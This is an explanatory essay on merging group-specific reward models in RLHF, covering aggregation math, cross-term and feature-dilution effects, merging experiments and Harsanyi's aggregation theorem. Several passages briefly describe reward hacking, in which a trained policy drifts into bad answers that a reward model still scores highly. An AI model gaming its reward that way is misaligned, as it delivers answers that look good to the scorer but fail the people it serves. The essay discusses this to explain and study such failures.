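# Does averaging the parameters of group-specific reward models aggregate preferences fairly?

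## Reward models, labeler groups and the proposal to merge them

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number rating the answer. Developers train it to predict the choices of people, called labelers, who compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. The reward model's scores then guide the training of a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

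Labelers have different preferences, and some of the differences follow country, religion, age or taste. To account for these differences, a developer can group labelers by demographics, culture or similar preferences and train one reward model on each group's comparisons. But the developer is usually training a single chatbot, so the group models have to be combined to produce a single score. Parameter averaging is a way to do this that takes little computation. The developer takes the mean of the group models' parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts, and uses the result as one reward model.

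*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reward-based training, recommends using a program instead of a learned reward model when a program can check the answer, as with a sum or code that must pass tests. The program uses fewer resources and is harder to fool. Learned reward models are still used for open-ended requests, such as those for advice or consolation, on which people are most likely to disagree.

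### From comparisons to a trained policy

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the pipeline that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote example answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned its GPT-3 model (trained it further) on them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and OpenAI split each ranking into pairs. It trained the reward model on these pairs, which covered some 33,000 prompts. Finally, OpenAI used the reward model's scores to train the language model.

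The link between pairs and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It assumes that the probability of preferring answer A to answer B is a logistic function of the difference in their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

If A has a reward of 2.0 and B a reward of 0.9, the difference is 1.1. Since σ(1.1) is about 0.75, the model predicts that three labelers in four will pick A. Training fits the rewards to the labelers' actual choices. For each pair, the developer computes a loss, −log σ(reward of the chosen answer − reward of the other), and adjusts the parameters to minimize the total over all pairs. Here the loss is 0.29 if the labeler chose A and 1.39 if the labeler chose B. If three labelers in four choose A, the total loss on that pair is smallest when the difference is about 1.1.

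Only the difference between rewards affects the prediction, so rewards of 12.0 and 10.9 would give the same prediction. The difference grows as more labelers agree. If 95 out of 100 labelers chose A, the best-fitting difference would be about 2.9. A group's reward scale is how far apart its reward model places good and bad answers, and two groups can have different scales even when they rank every answer the same way.

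The language model in training is called the policy. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point. The reward model is only an approximation, and a policy that moves too far tends to produce bad answers that the reward model scores highly, a failure known as reward hacking. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the ideal outcome of balancing reward against this penalty: the policy multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(β × reward) and rescales, where β sets how strongly the reward changes the policy.

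Suppose two answers start out equally likely and differ in reward by 1.1. At β = 1, the trained policy gives the favored answer 75% of the time, matching the share of labelers who prefer it. At β = 5, the odds become 3⁵, or 243 to 1, so the policy almost never gives the answer that a quarter of the labelers wanted. Even a small lead in the final score therefore matters a great deal.

### Opposite labels without a mistake

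*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example, which is plausible but only an illustration. A user writes to a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." One user base prefers a reply that affirms the user's religious faith and expresses hope that it will bring strength. Another prefers a secular reply saying that healing takes time. The two groups will label the replies in opposite ways without anyone making a mistake, because which reply is better depends on who receives it.

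The Bradley–Terry model cannot represent this kind of disagreement, because it gives each answer one reward and can only treat conflicting labels as noise around that reward. If 75% of one group prefer the religious reply, 75% of the other prefer the secular one, and both groups supply equally many comparisons, the overall split is 50–50. The fitted difference in reward is then zero, just as it would be if everyone had found the replies equally good. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, from a course on these methods, lists other ways real preferences violate the assumptions behind a single score: they change over time, depend on framing, and have several dimensions that the score collapses into one.

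Ordinary data collection makes the two kinds of conflict hard to tell apart. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, but because of cost, most comparisons had only one labeler. To test whether preferences carry over from some labelers to others, they split the labelers into five sets and trained reward models on four sets at a time. The models were 72.4% accurate for labelers in the training data and 69.6% accurate for those left out. The drop is small, but the labelers came from a narrow pool, mostly English-speaking contractors in the United States and Southeast Asia who had passed a common screening test. Ouyang and colleagues also stated plainly that no single system can match everyone's preferences at once.

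There is some evidence that reward models match the views of some groups in the wider public better than others. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) compared reward models' scores on survey questions with the answers of demographic groups. The order of the groups, from best matched to worst, was similar across reward models, so choosing a different existing model would not help the worst-matched groups.

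Training a reward model on a group's own comparisons might help it predict that group's preferences. In *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned separate reward models for seven countries, including Chile, Israel and South Africa, all from the same starting reward model. With a small starting model, plain fine-tuning on each country's data raised average accuracy on that country's preferences from 58.6% to 62.1%, although South Africa's figure fell. With a larger starting model, the average rose only from 62.6% to 62.9%. A refined training method did somewhat better. Oh and colleagues kept the seven models separate instead of merging them.

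They also warn that countries are not monolithic, and a survey by Zhang and colleagues supports this. The researchers asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose among replies selected to express different values, such as secular or traditional ones. Every country had many people on each side. A reward model for Brazil therefore hides disagreement among Brazilians even before anyone merges it with another model.

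### Three ways to combine the groups

The default is pooled training, in which the developer combines the comparisons from all groups into one dataset and trains one reward model on it. In the example above, if the group that prefers the religious reply supplies 80% of the comparisons, the overall split becomes 65 to 35 and the religious reply gets the higher reward for everyone. With enough data, pooled training ranks answers as the Borda count, a classical voting rule, would. It requires all the data to be in one place.

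Reward averaging keeps the group models separate. Each model scores the answer, and the developer takes the mean or a weighted mean of the scores. For two groups with weights w₁ and w₂ that add up to 1, the final score is w₁ × r₁(answer) + w₂ × r₂(answer). Every group's model has to run on every answer.

Parameter averaging combines the two models before any answers are scored. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the models' full lists of parameters, the developer computes w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂, where the weights w₁ and w₂ are the merge coefficients. The developer then uses a single model with the resulting parameters to score the answers. Both models began from the same parameters θ₀, so each equals θ₀ plus an update, the change produced by training on its group's comparisons. Averaging the models is therefore the same as adding the weighted average of their updates to θ₀.

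| | What the developer combines | What it needs | Models running to score an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | The groups' comparisons | All data in one place | One |
| Reward averaging | The group models' scores | Access to every group model at scoring time | One per group |
| Parameter averaging | The group models' parameters | The same architecture and a shared starting model | One |

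Reward models must share a starting model for averaging to work. In *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) trained pairs of small networks to recognize handwritten digits, each network on its own sample of images. The average of the two networks performed badly when they started from different random parameters, but beat both of them on the full set of images when they started from the same ones. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) explains why. A network's internal units can be reordered without changing what the network computes, so units in the same position in two independently trained networks usually do unrelated jobs, and averaging them produces a useless result. If the networks start from the same parameters, the units in each position have matching jobs from the outset.

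Models fine-tuned from the same starting point can be interpolated without the merged model's accuracy falling below the interpolation of their individual accuracies, an observation called linear mode connectivity. But accuracy has to be measured against a single set of correct answers. The two digit networks share one, since both should label a seven as a seven. The two groups in the bereavement example give opposite answers, so the merged model's accuracy is undefined until someone specifies which group's answers count as correct.

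### Where the proposal comes from

The idea of merging reward models across groups began as an aside in *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024). *WARM* averaged the parameters of several reward models and reported that this made reward hacking harder. The models all learned from the same preference dataset, but differed in details such as the order of the examples and the learning rate. A single large language model provided the labels in place of humans, so the experiment did not include groups with different preferences. In the discussion, though, Ramé and colleagues called it a "straightforward extension" to combine reward models trained on different datasets, for example from different clusters of labelers. They added that unequal merge coefficients could produce personalized policies, and that the method would suit federated learning, where data should stay private.

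The other, older source is federated learning, which trains a shared model on data that never leave their owners. These owners, called clients, may be phones, hospitals or companies. McMahan and colleagues introduced the usual algorithm, federated averaging. In each round, a server sends the current model to a selection of clients. Each client trains it for a while on its own data and sends back only the changed parameters. The server averages these, weighting each client by its number of training examples, and the next round starts from the average. A client with 8,000 comparisons thus counts four times as much as one with 2,000. Merging finished reward models amounts to the extreme case of a single round, in which every client trains to the end and the server averages once.

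Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied this to human preferences in *Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs*. They start from a design in which each user trains a reward model locally and the server averages these into a global one. They saw two problems with it, the computing load on users' devices and the conflict between users' preferences, and replaced the reward model with a lighter one that only picks the better of two answers. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) study the conflict directly in *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity*, with simulated clients who give opposite labels to the same pair because some want elementary explanations and others want PhD-level ones. Averaging across groups that disagree therefore already happens, at least in research.

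One advantage of merging is that it saves memory and computing. The memory and computing that reward averaging needs grow in proportion to the number of models. With seven country models, reward averaging takes about seven times as much computing per answer as a merged model does, and training a policy requires scoring a very large number of answers.

Privacy is another reason to average parameters. What people ask a chatbot after a death, and which reply comforts them, is sensitive information, and Wu and colleagues point to European and Californian data-protection law as a barrier to collecting it. Parameter averaging lets each group share a trained model without sharing its comparisons. This protection is only partial. McMahan and colleagues note that for some simple models an update reveals exactly which words a user typed, and that attacks on larger models remain possible. *APPA* (Srewa,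 Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) also avoids gathering the preference data centrally, but it combines the groups' rewards instead of their parameters. Parameter averaging offers this privacy while requiring only one model to be run.

Merging also makes upkeep easier. Groups can train in parallel without communicating. If one group's preferences change, the developer retrains that group's model and adds the weighted difference between its new and old parameters to the merged model. Changing the merge coefficients requires no training. These updates work cleanly only when the models are merged once, at the end of training. After many federated rounds, each client's model depends on the others' training, so the developer can't simply remove one group's contribution.

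These engineering reasons would be sufficient if the group models were several attempts at the same target. A developer could then choose whichever merge coefficients gave the highest accuracy. But when the groups want different things, the merged model still has to score the religious reply above, below or level with the secular one, and the policy will exaggerate any gap. Halpern and colleagues observe that a reward model fitted to people who truly disagree sets the trade-offs between them while hiding the mechanism that set them. With parameter averaging, that mechanism is a mean over billions of numbers, none of which is anyone's preference. Some people's preferences still prevail, and judging whether the merge is fair requires knowing whose and by what rule.

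## What parameter averaging computes

The rule behind a merge is easiest to find in reward models that are linear in fixed features. A feature here is any measurable property of an answer, such as how much religious comfort or practical advice it offers. A linear reward model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses this form to describe people with different tastes. Everyone's reward depends on the same list of features, φ, but each type of person i has a separate list of weights, θᵢ:

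rᵢ(answer) = θᵢ · φ(answer).

Suppose group 1 gives religious comfort a weight of 2 and group 2 gives it −1, while both give practical advice a weight of 1. A reply with one unit of comfort and half a unit of advice scores 2.5 under group 1's model and −0.5 under group 2's, for a mean of 1.0. Averaging the parameters first gives weights of 0.5 and 1, and the merged model also scores the reply at 1.0. The two methods agree because multiplication distributes over addition:

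(w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂) · φ = w₁(θ₁ · φ) + w₂(θ₂ · φ).

The left side is parameter averaging and the right side is reward averaging. They are equal for every answer, every choice of merge coefficients and any number of groups, however strongly the groups disagree. For linear models, the aggregation rule is therefore a weighted sum of the groups' rewards, which one can read as a measure of collective welfare. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) estimates the mean of all labelers' weight lists, using the time each labeler took to choose as a clue to how strong the preference was.

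A reward model is usually a language model with an extra linear layer on top, which turns the model's internal representation of an answer (its features) into a single number. If a developer trains only that layer on each group's comparisons, the features stay fixed, so the linear case holds and the equality is exact. Usually, though, training also changes the layers below, and then each group's model has its own features.

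### Where the equality breaks

Two parameters are enough to show the failure. Let x be the amount of some feature in an answer. The first layer multiplies it by w and the second multiplies the result by a, so the reward is a·w·x. (Here w is a parameter inside the model, and both merge coefficients are one half.)

| | a | w | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1's model | 3 | 1 | 3x |
| Group 2's model | −1 | −2 | 2x |
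| Reward averaging | | | 2.5x |
| Parameter averaging | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5x |

Both groups want more x, and the merged model gives higher scores to answers with less of it. This violates unanimity, the requirement that if everyone prefers one answer to another, the collective ranking does too. Hardly any voting rule in serious use fails that test. Multiplying out the merged reward shows where the reversal comes from:

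½(a₁ + a₂) × ½(w₁ + w₂) = ¼(a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + a₁w₂ + a₂w₁) = ¼(3 + 2 − 6 − 1) = −0.5.

The terms a₁w₁ and a₂w₂ are the groups' own preferences. The other two terms pair one group's first layer with the other group's second layer, although these layers were not trained together. Here, those two terms outweigh the first two.

The same cross terms appear in LoRA, a widely used, efficient way of fine-tuning large models. LoRA keeps a model's large matrices fixed, trains two thin matrices A and B for each of them, and adds the product BA to the original. *CFLoRA* (2026) points out that when a server averages its clients' A and B matrices separately, it does not get the average of their products, and that the error may grow with the amount of training each client does. *Amortizing Federated Adaptation* (2026) calls the cross terms "chimeric" because they match no client's adaptation. A developer can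 avoid this error by multiplying out each group's matrices and averaging the products. This removes the cross terms within each layer, but cross terms between layers remain because each layer's output feeds into the next.

The example also shows a more basic problem. Group 2's reward of 2x could equally well come from a = 1 and w = 2. Group 2's model would score every answer exactly as before, but the merged model would now have a = 2 and w = 1.5, for a reward of 3x. So the result depends on which of two sets of parameters training happened to reach, even though both represent the same preferences. Strictly speaking, parameter averaging is not an aggregation rule, since an aggregation rule takes preferences as its input. It behaves like one only when something else makes the parameters comparable.

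### What a shared starting model contributes

When two groups' reward models are trained from the same starting model, their parameters can stay close enough that averaging the parameters gives nearly the same reward as averaging the rewards. Suppose each model computes the reward awx and starts from a = 1.5 and w = 1.5. Training moves group 1's model to a = 1.8 and w = 1.7 and group 2's to a = 1.4 and w = 1.4, so their rewards are 3.06x and 1.96x. Reward averaging gives 2.51x, and parameter averaging gives 1.6 × 1.55 × x = 2.48x. The gap of 0.03x is small because it equals ¼(a₁ − a₂)(w₁ − w₂)x, and both differences are small.

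To get from that start to a = −1 and w = −2, group 2's model would have to change the sign of both parameters. Unless both reached zero at the same moment, one would be positive and the other negative for part of training, and the model would then score answers with more x lower, against the group's own labels. Training adjusts parameters to fit the labels better, so it would not normally go that way. A shared start therefore makes the reversal unlikely when the groups agree. It helps less when they disagree, because for a group that wants less x, one of the two parameters has to change sign, which takes its model further from the others.

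The general argument uses a first-order Taylor expansion, which replaces a curved function near a point by a straight line. Write τᵢ for group i's update to the starting parameters θ₀. Let g be the gradient, the list of how much an answer's score changes per small change in each parameter. For small updates,

r(θ₀ + τᵢ) ≈ r(θ₀) + g · τᵢ.

Inserting the averaged update w₁τ₁ + w₂τ₂ gives r(θ₀) + w₁(g · τ₁) + w₂(g · τ₂), where w₁ and w₂ are the merge coefficients. Because the coefficients add up to 1, this is the weighted mean of the two groups' scores. A deep reward model close to its starting point behaves like a linear one whose features are the entries of g. *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) gives a proof along these lines. In that proof, the error is proportional to the square of the distance between the models, so halving the distance cuts the error to about a quarter.

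But even a small approximation error can matter when groups disagree. Suppose one group's model favors the religious reply by 1.1 and the other's favors the secular reply by 1.1. With equal coefficients, the first-order terms cancel, so the approximation error determines which reply scores higher. If that error is 0.2 and the two replies start out equally likely, a policy trained at β = 5 will give the higher-scoring reply almost three times as often as the other. Neither group's preferences nor the choice of weights would explain this difference.

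### How close the models have to stay

Researchers have mostly measured closeness indirectly, through the accuracy of the models between two endpoints. *Model Merging* (2026) traces linear mode connectivity to the narrow question of whether one can move in a straight line between two trained models without losing performance, when both training runs started from the same parameters but saw the data in different random orders. The usual measure is the loss barrier, which is how far the loss along the line rises above the average loss of the two endpoints. Song and Zheng give an upper limit for the midpoint that again depends on the squared distance between the models. Their limit assumes that both models have finished training and are evaluated with the same loss.

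Shared pretraining, the long initial phase in which a language model learns from large amounts of text, seems to matter more for connectivity than shared starting parameters. Ramé and colleagues note that connectivity generally fails for networks trained from scratch, even from the same random parameters, and holds when the models share their pretraining. The small digit networks of McMahan and colleagues did average well from a shared random start, but they are a much easier case. *Task Vector Descent* (2026) adds that large models have many more parameters than they need, which also makes connectivity more likely, but it does not claim that any two fine-tuned models will merge safely. If the models don't share pretraining, the developer has to line up their internal units before averaging them. Li (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*,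 did this for independently trained language models by learning a transformation for each one that leaves its outputs unchanged, which reduced the barrier between them almost to zero.

Longer fine-tuning makes averaging worse, even when the barrier between the models is low. In *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026) trained separate experts in mathematics, code, following instructions, multilingual questions and safety from the same small language model, and repeated this at three model sizes. They trained each expert for up to five times as long as was best for it alone. The barrier between experts grew steadily but stayed moderate, probably because the experts were trained with LoRA, which limits how far a model can move. By the end, the plain average of the experts had still lost 14 to 23 percentage points of accuracy. It did best when the experts had trained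 for less than their individual optimum. A developer who trains each group's reward model until it fits that group as well as possible may therefore be past the point where the models average well.

### Features that only some models learn

Even when models are close enough to merge without obvious damage, parameter averaging can treat a feature differently from reward averaging if only some of the models have learned it. Ramé and colleagues derived the size of this effect in a simplified two-layer network. The lower layer either detects a feature (1) or does not (0), and the final layer gives the feature a weight of 1 if it is detected and 0 if not. The feature's effect on the score is the product of these two values.

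If a share p of the models learn the feature, then under reward averaging those models contribute 1 × 1 and the rest contribute 0 × 0, so the feature's average effect is p. Under parameter averaging, the merged detector has strength p and the merged weight is p, so the feature's effect is p × p = p². By the same reasoning, the effect in a network with L layers, each of which has to learn its part, is p to the power L.

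Ramé and colleagues use p for the probability that a given training run, out of many on the same data, learns a feature. They do not interpret p as the share of labeler groups that care about a feature, but the algebra is the same under that reading. Suppose ten groups each train a reward model and only two of them care about a feature such as whether a reply respects a particular mourning custom. Reward averaging gives that feature a weight of 0.2, and parameter averaging gives it 0.04. A feature that eight groups care about gets weights of 0.8 and 0.64 respectively. The majority's feature therefore gets four times the weight of the minority's under reward averaging and sixteen times under parameter averaging.

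This depends heavily on whether the other eight models detect the feature. If all ten models detect it, seven groups like it (+1) and three dislike it (−1), the merged detector has full strength and the merged weight is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Reward averaging also gives 0.4. A single identity covers all of these cases, including the a·w·x example:

mean of (a × w) = (mean of a) × (mean of w) + covariance of a and w.

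Reward averaging computes the left side, and parameter averaging computes the first product on the right. Parameter averaging therefore leaves out the covariance, which measures whether the groups whose models detect a feature more strongly also give it more weight.

| Ten groups with equal merge coefficients | Reward averaging | Parameter averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Two models detect and value the feature, eight do neither | 0.2 | 0.04 |
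| All models start with a detector of strength 0.5; two raise it to 1 and value the feature | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| All models detect the feature fully, two value it | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| All models detect the feature fully, seven value it and three object to it | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The lower rows are probably more realistic for familiar subjects. A pretrained language model can already recognize religious language, so groups that disagree about religious replies mostly disagree about the sign and size of a weight, and parameter averaging should come close to reward averaging. The extra penalty falls on features that the pretrained model represents poorly and that a reward model had to learn from a group's own data. Those features are likely to reflect the concerns of groups that are also rare in the pretraining text, and such groups are often the reason for training separate reward models.

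### The 2024 experiments

The p² result was an attempt to explain an observation by Ramé and colleagues. They trained small reward models to judge summaries of Reddit posts. When they interpolated between two of these models and tested them on summaries from unfamiliar language models, parameter averaging and reward averaging had nearly the same accuracy, as the Taylor argument predicts. They then swapped 25% of the training labels at random and compared the two methods again.

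The merged model agreed with the swapped labels less often than reward averaging did, so it had memorized fewer of the errors. It was slightly worse on the correct training labels and better on the unfamiliar summaries, by less than about one percentage point. The proposed explanation is that a random error follows no general pattern, so each run has to memorize it through features peculiar to that run. Such features have a low p, and squaring p makes it smaller still.

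The effect on the final policy was much larger. In a separate experiment without swapped labels, a policy trained with the average of six reward models beat one trained with the best single reward model 79.4% of the time, as judged by the language model that had supplied the labels. Averaging ten models delayed reward hacking further but did not raise peak performance. Ramé and colleagues also warn that averaging does not remove a flaw that all the models share. If every model favors long summaries, so will the average. In later work, *UMM-RM* (2025) trains several expert components inside one reward model and then merges them, again to reduce reliance on features that only one expert uses. It notes that the gain in stability may bring additional bias.

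These results come from small models, several generations old, that were all trained to predict the same labels on a single task. In that setting, giving less weight to what only a few models have learned is clearly useful.

### Random errors and minority views

Merging reward models suppresses random label errors, but this is not evidence that it also erases a minority group's preferences. Label errors are random, so one flipped label does not help predict the next, whereas a group's preference is systematic. Hundreds or thousands of the group's comparisons point the same way, so any reward model trained on them should learn the preference and apply it to new prompts. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) makes the related point that disagreement among annotators reflects real diversity and not just labeling noise.

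It is not evidence of safety either. The number p measures how many of the merged models have a feature, not why they have it. A preference can be completely systematic within one group and still be absent from the other nine models.

Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023) tested something close to this in *Fuse to Forget*. They fine-tuned copies of BERT, a small language model, to tell positive movie reviews from negative ones. Each copy also learned a different artificial rule, for example that one special symbol means "negative" and another means "positive". The rules were fully systematic, and each copy was trained until it followed its rule more than 95% of the time. The researchers then averaged the parameters of six copies with six different rules. The merged model classified ordinary reviews slightly better than the individual copies did, but its accuracy on the rules was around chance.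 Even with two copies, both rules were lost when the average weighted the copies about equally. When two copies shared a rule, that rule survived with only a small drop in accuracy.

They also trained a single model on all six datasets together, and it kept more of the minority rules than parameter averaging did. This should worry anyone who hopes to protect small groups by training a reward model for each and then merging the models. But the experiment used a small classifier rather than a reward model. It also compared parameter averaging with pooled training rather than with averaged predictions, so we cannot tell how much of the loss comes from the squaring and how much from ordinary dilution. Each rule was something the other copies had learned nothing about, like the mourning custom, so the experiment provides little evidence about features that every model detects but the groups judge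 in opposite ways.

Zaman and colleagues present the forgetting as an advantage. In another experiment, they merged a classifier that had learned a gender bias with one that had learned an age bias, and reported that merging can reduce such biases by up to 68%. This is a good result if the unshared pattern is a prejudice, but the arithmetic would be the same if the pattern were a religious minority's considered view.

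A similar loss appears in Kozodoi and colleagues' work, where only one of five experts, the safety expert, had trained on refusing harmful requests. With their largest model, the plain average of the five experts refused at most 25.5% of the harmful requests in a test. TIES, a merging method that drops small parameter changes and resolves sign conflicts before averaging, reached 68.5% with experts from the same training runs. The refusal behavior was still recoverable from the experts' parameters, but plain averaging had diluted it.

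### Interpolating between different rewards

The experiments so far either gave all models the same target or gave each one an unrelated extra target. Training models on different rewards and then interpolating their parameters is closer to the case of conflicting groups. This requires a version of linear mode connectivity that does not depend on a single set of correct answers. *Rewarded soups* defines one in which the merged model should score, on each reward, at least as high as the weighted average of the original models' scores.

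This connectivity condition guarantees a useful compromise only when the objectives allow one, so it guarantees very little for groups with opposite preferences. Suppose group 1's reward model matches group 1's labels on 90% of the disputed pairs, and so matches group 2's opposite labels on 10%, while group 2's model does the reverse. An equal merge meets the condition if it matches each group's labels on half of those pairs, which random guessing would also achieve on average.

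The main experiments in *Rewarded soups* took a 7-billion-parameter language model, trained one copy of the policy on each of two rewards, and interpolated between the copies' parameters. For news summaries, one reward measured completeness and the other factual accuracy. The paper compared interpolation with training a new policy for each weighted mixture of the two rewards, which takes many times more computation. It scored each method by the area between its trade-off curve and an ideal point, so lower is better. Interpolation did slightly worse than retraining on news summaries (0.367 against 0.340), slightly better on summaries of Reddit posts (1.176 against 1.186), and equally well on an image-captioning task (0.140 for both).

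Rame and colleagues averaged policies, not reward models, and their results were weaker when the rewards conflicted more. In captioning, retraining did better than parameter averaging when one of the two measures was an outlier that conflicted with the others. In image generation, the results got worse after they added a reward inversely related to image quality. They acknowledge that fully antagonistic rewards are likely to give less favorable results, because training on them moves the models further apart. In the captioning test, averaging the models' predictions also worked better than averaging their parameters.

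In *Merge and Guide*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained value models for different objectives from the same starting model, then compared merging their parameters with averaging their outputs. Value models score text by predicting how good an unfinished answer will turn out to be, and they can steer a language model as it writes. For helpfulness against harmlessness, the two methods gave nearly identical trade-offs. For two measures of summary quality, one kind of merged value model was better than the average of outputs, although a few merged models fell slightly below the straight-line minimum that connectivity requires. For helpfulness against humor, averaging the outputs was slightly better for one kind of value model. Raising an objective's coefficient raised the result on that objective more reliably with merging than with averaging outputs.

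The result from Xie and colleagues is the best support for treating a merged reward model as a low-compute substitute for averaging rewards. Its main weakness is that it concerns helpfulness, harmlessness and humor, which are different qualities that a good answer can combine. Xie and colleagues did not test groups that rank the same pair of replies in opposite orders, where no ranking can satisfy both groups.

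Even when interpolation works perfectly, it produces a range of models, each a different compromise set by the merge coefficients, and gives no reason to choose one of them. On the Pareto front, the curve of best attainable trade-offs, a developer can improve the result for one reward only by worsening it for another. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) treats the choice as a separate problem and infers the coefficients from the comparisons that each user or set of like-minded users makes.

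Giving two groups equal weight does not determine the merge coefficients. *Rewarded soups* analyzes a simplified case in which each reward falls with the squared distance from the model that maximizes it. If group 1's reward falls four times as steeply as group 2's, the equally weighted sum of the rewards is highest when the merge coefficients are 0.8 for group 1's model and 0.2 for group 2's. In practice, *Rewarded soups* recommends trying various coefficients and keeping those that score best on the user's own reward. When the users are groups that disagree, no such reward exists until someone decides how to weigh the groups.

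## The average as a judgment of collective welfare

When a merge works as intended, it ranks answers by a weighted sum of the groups' rewards. A developer who trains a policy on that ranking accepts the ethical claim that the best answer is the one with the largest weighted sum of utilities, where a group's utility is how good the answer is for that group. This form of utilitarianism allows a heavy loss for one group if the others gain enough. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), which learns a separate reward for each party, notes that a high average can coexist with a low value for some of them. It treats the choice of welfare function as a normative decision, separate from the statistical task of learning the rewards. Developers who average parameters may not notice that they are also making this normative decision.

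### The Moral Machine precedent

Researchers averaged people's preference models before anyone proposed doing so for chatbots. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used 18 million choices from the Moral Machine, a website where 1.3 million visitors decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. They described each outcome by 23 features, such as the number of victims and whether they were crossing legally. They fitted a list of weights for each visitor, using a model similar to Bradley–Terry but with a normal curve instead of a logistic one, and then averaged all 1.3 million lists. Because every model was linear in the same fixed features, averaging the weights was equivalent to averaging the rewards.

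They wanted to reproduce a vote. Ideally, the averaged model would generate the same spread of rankings as the voters' own models, but they saw no straightforward way to compute such a model, so they matched the voters' mean utilities instead. They also proved that the outcome with the highest averaged score would be a winner under most common voting rules, including plurality and the Borda count. But the theorem applies those rules to rankings generated by the averaged model, so the averaging has already settled the voters' disagreements and the vote doesn't change the result.

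To see how much this mattered, Noothigattu and colleagues sampled rankings from the individual voters' models and found the Borda winner. The averaged model chose the same outcome in 98.2% of dilemmas with two options and 95.1% of those with ten, but the test did not single out dilemmas on which large groups of voters disagreed. The individual models were also rough, since each voter had supplied only about 14 choices. In a simulation with ten features and 20 voters, even 30 choices per voter led to the right winner only 84.3% of the time.

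Later work applied the same data to groups. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) describes parameter averaging as a common approach to automated voting, and fits one model per country instead of one per person. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) fits a Bradley–Terry model to each of 137 countries. It then treats each country as approving a fixed share of the options, such as its top 20%, which avoids the comparison of utility sizes across countries that reward averaging depends on.

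### Harsanyi's theorem

Why should anyone add utilities at all? In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi derived a weighted sum from premises that do not mention sums. They concern lotteries, meaning options with several possible outcomes and a known probability for each. A chatbot's policy is itself a lottery, since it gives each possible answer with some probability. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states the premises for a fixed population:

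- **Individual rationality.** Each person's ranking of lotteries obeys the axioms of expected utility theory. One can then assign a number to each outcome, its utility for that person, so that the person ranks lotteries by their average utility.
- **Collective rationality.** The ranking of lotteries as better or worse overall obeys the same axioms.
- **The Pareto principle.** If lottery P is at least as good as lottery Q for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

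Together, these assumptions imply that the overall value of an outcome is a weighted sum of the individual utilities, which Mongin (1994) writes as u = Σ aᵢuᵢ + b. To see why, suppose answer A is worth 1 to one person and 0 to another, answer B is worth 0 to the first and 1 to the second, and a compromise C is worth 0.5 to each. A coin flip between A and B also gives both people an expected utility of 0.5, so by the Pareto principle it is exactly as good overall as C. By collective rationality, the flip's overall value is halfway between the values of A and B, so C's value must be too. The same argument applies to any probabilities, and only a weighted sum gives the required value in every case.

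People who care about equality can object that C leaves both people with something, while the coin flip always leaves one of them with nothing, and that this difference doesn't count in C's favor under the theorem. The economist Peter Diamond raised a different objection in 1967, against collective rationality. He argued that even if A and B are equally good overall, flipping a coin may be fairer than choosing either outright, because it gives both people a chance. Under a weighted sum, fairness is never a reason for a chatbot to alternate between a religious and a secular reply. Greaves also reports an objection to the Pareto principle, that people have authority over their own tastes but their factual beliefs don't deserve the same deference. For example, labelers may prefer a medical answer because they wrongly believe it is accurate.

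The best-known dispute is about what the utilities measure. They come from choices between gambles, and Amartya Sen argued that nothing in the theorem connects them to well-being. A person's well-being might follow one of the many other scales that rank the certain outcomes in the same order. Overall good would then be a sum of utilities but not of well-being. According to *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, John Broome calls this the "standard objection". Harsanyi replied that someone who always maximizes a sum of these utilities but refuses to call them welfare is only disguising a commitment to utilitarianism.

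Greaves mostly sides with Harsanyi, arguing that words like "well-being" had no precise numerical scale before decision theory supplied one, so there was no independent quantity that the utilities could fail to measure. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) reply differently. They assume that the utilitarian ranking of riskless outcomes extends to a ranking of lotteries that meets the theorem's conditions, and conclude that the theorem then implies ranking outcomes by a weighted version of the utilitarian sum.

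Even on a sympathetic reading, Harsanyi's theorem does not determine how much weight each person's utility should get. Each person's utilities come from that person's choices alone, so they have no common unit, and Greaves accepts the criticism that the theorem establishes only weighted utilitarianism. *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (D'Aspremont and Mongin, 2008) obtains a symmetric formula by adding an anonymity requirement, under which it does not matter who has which utilities. That version also relies on comparing differences in utility between people.

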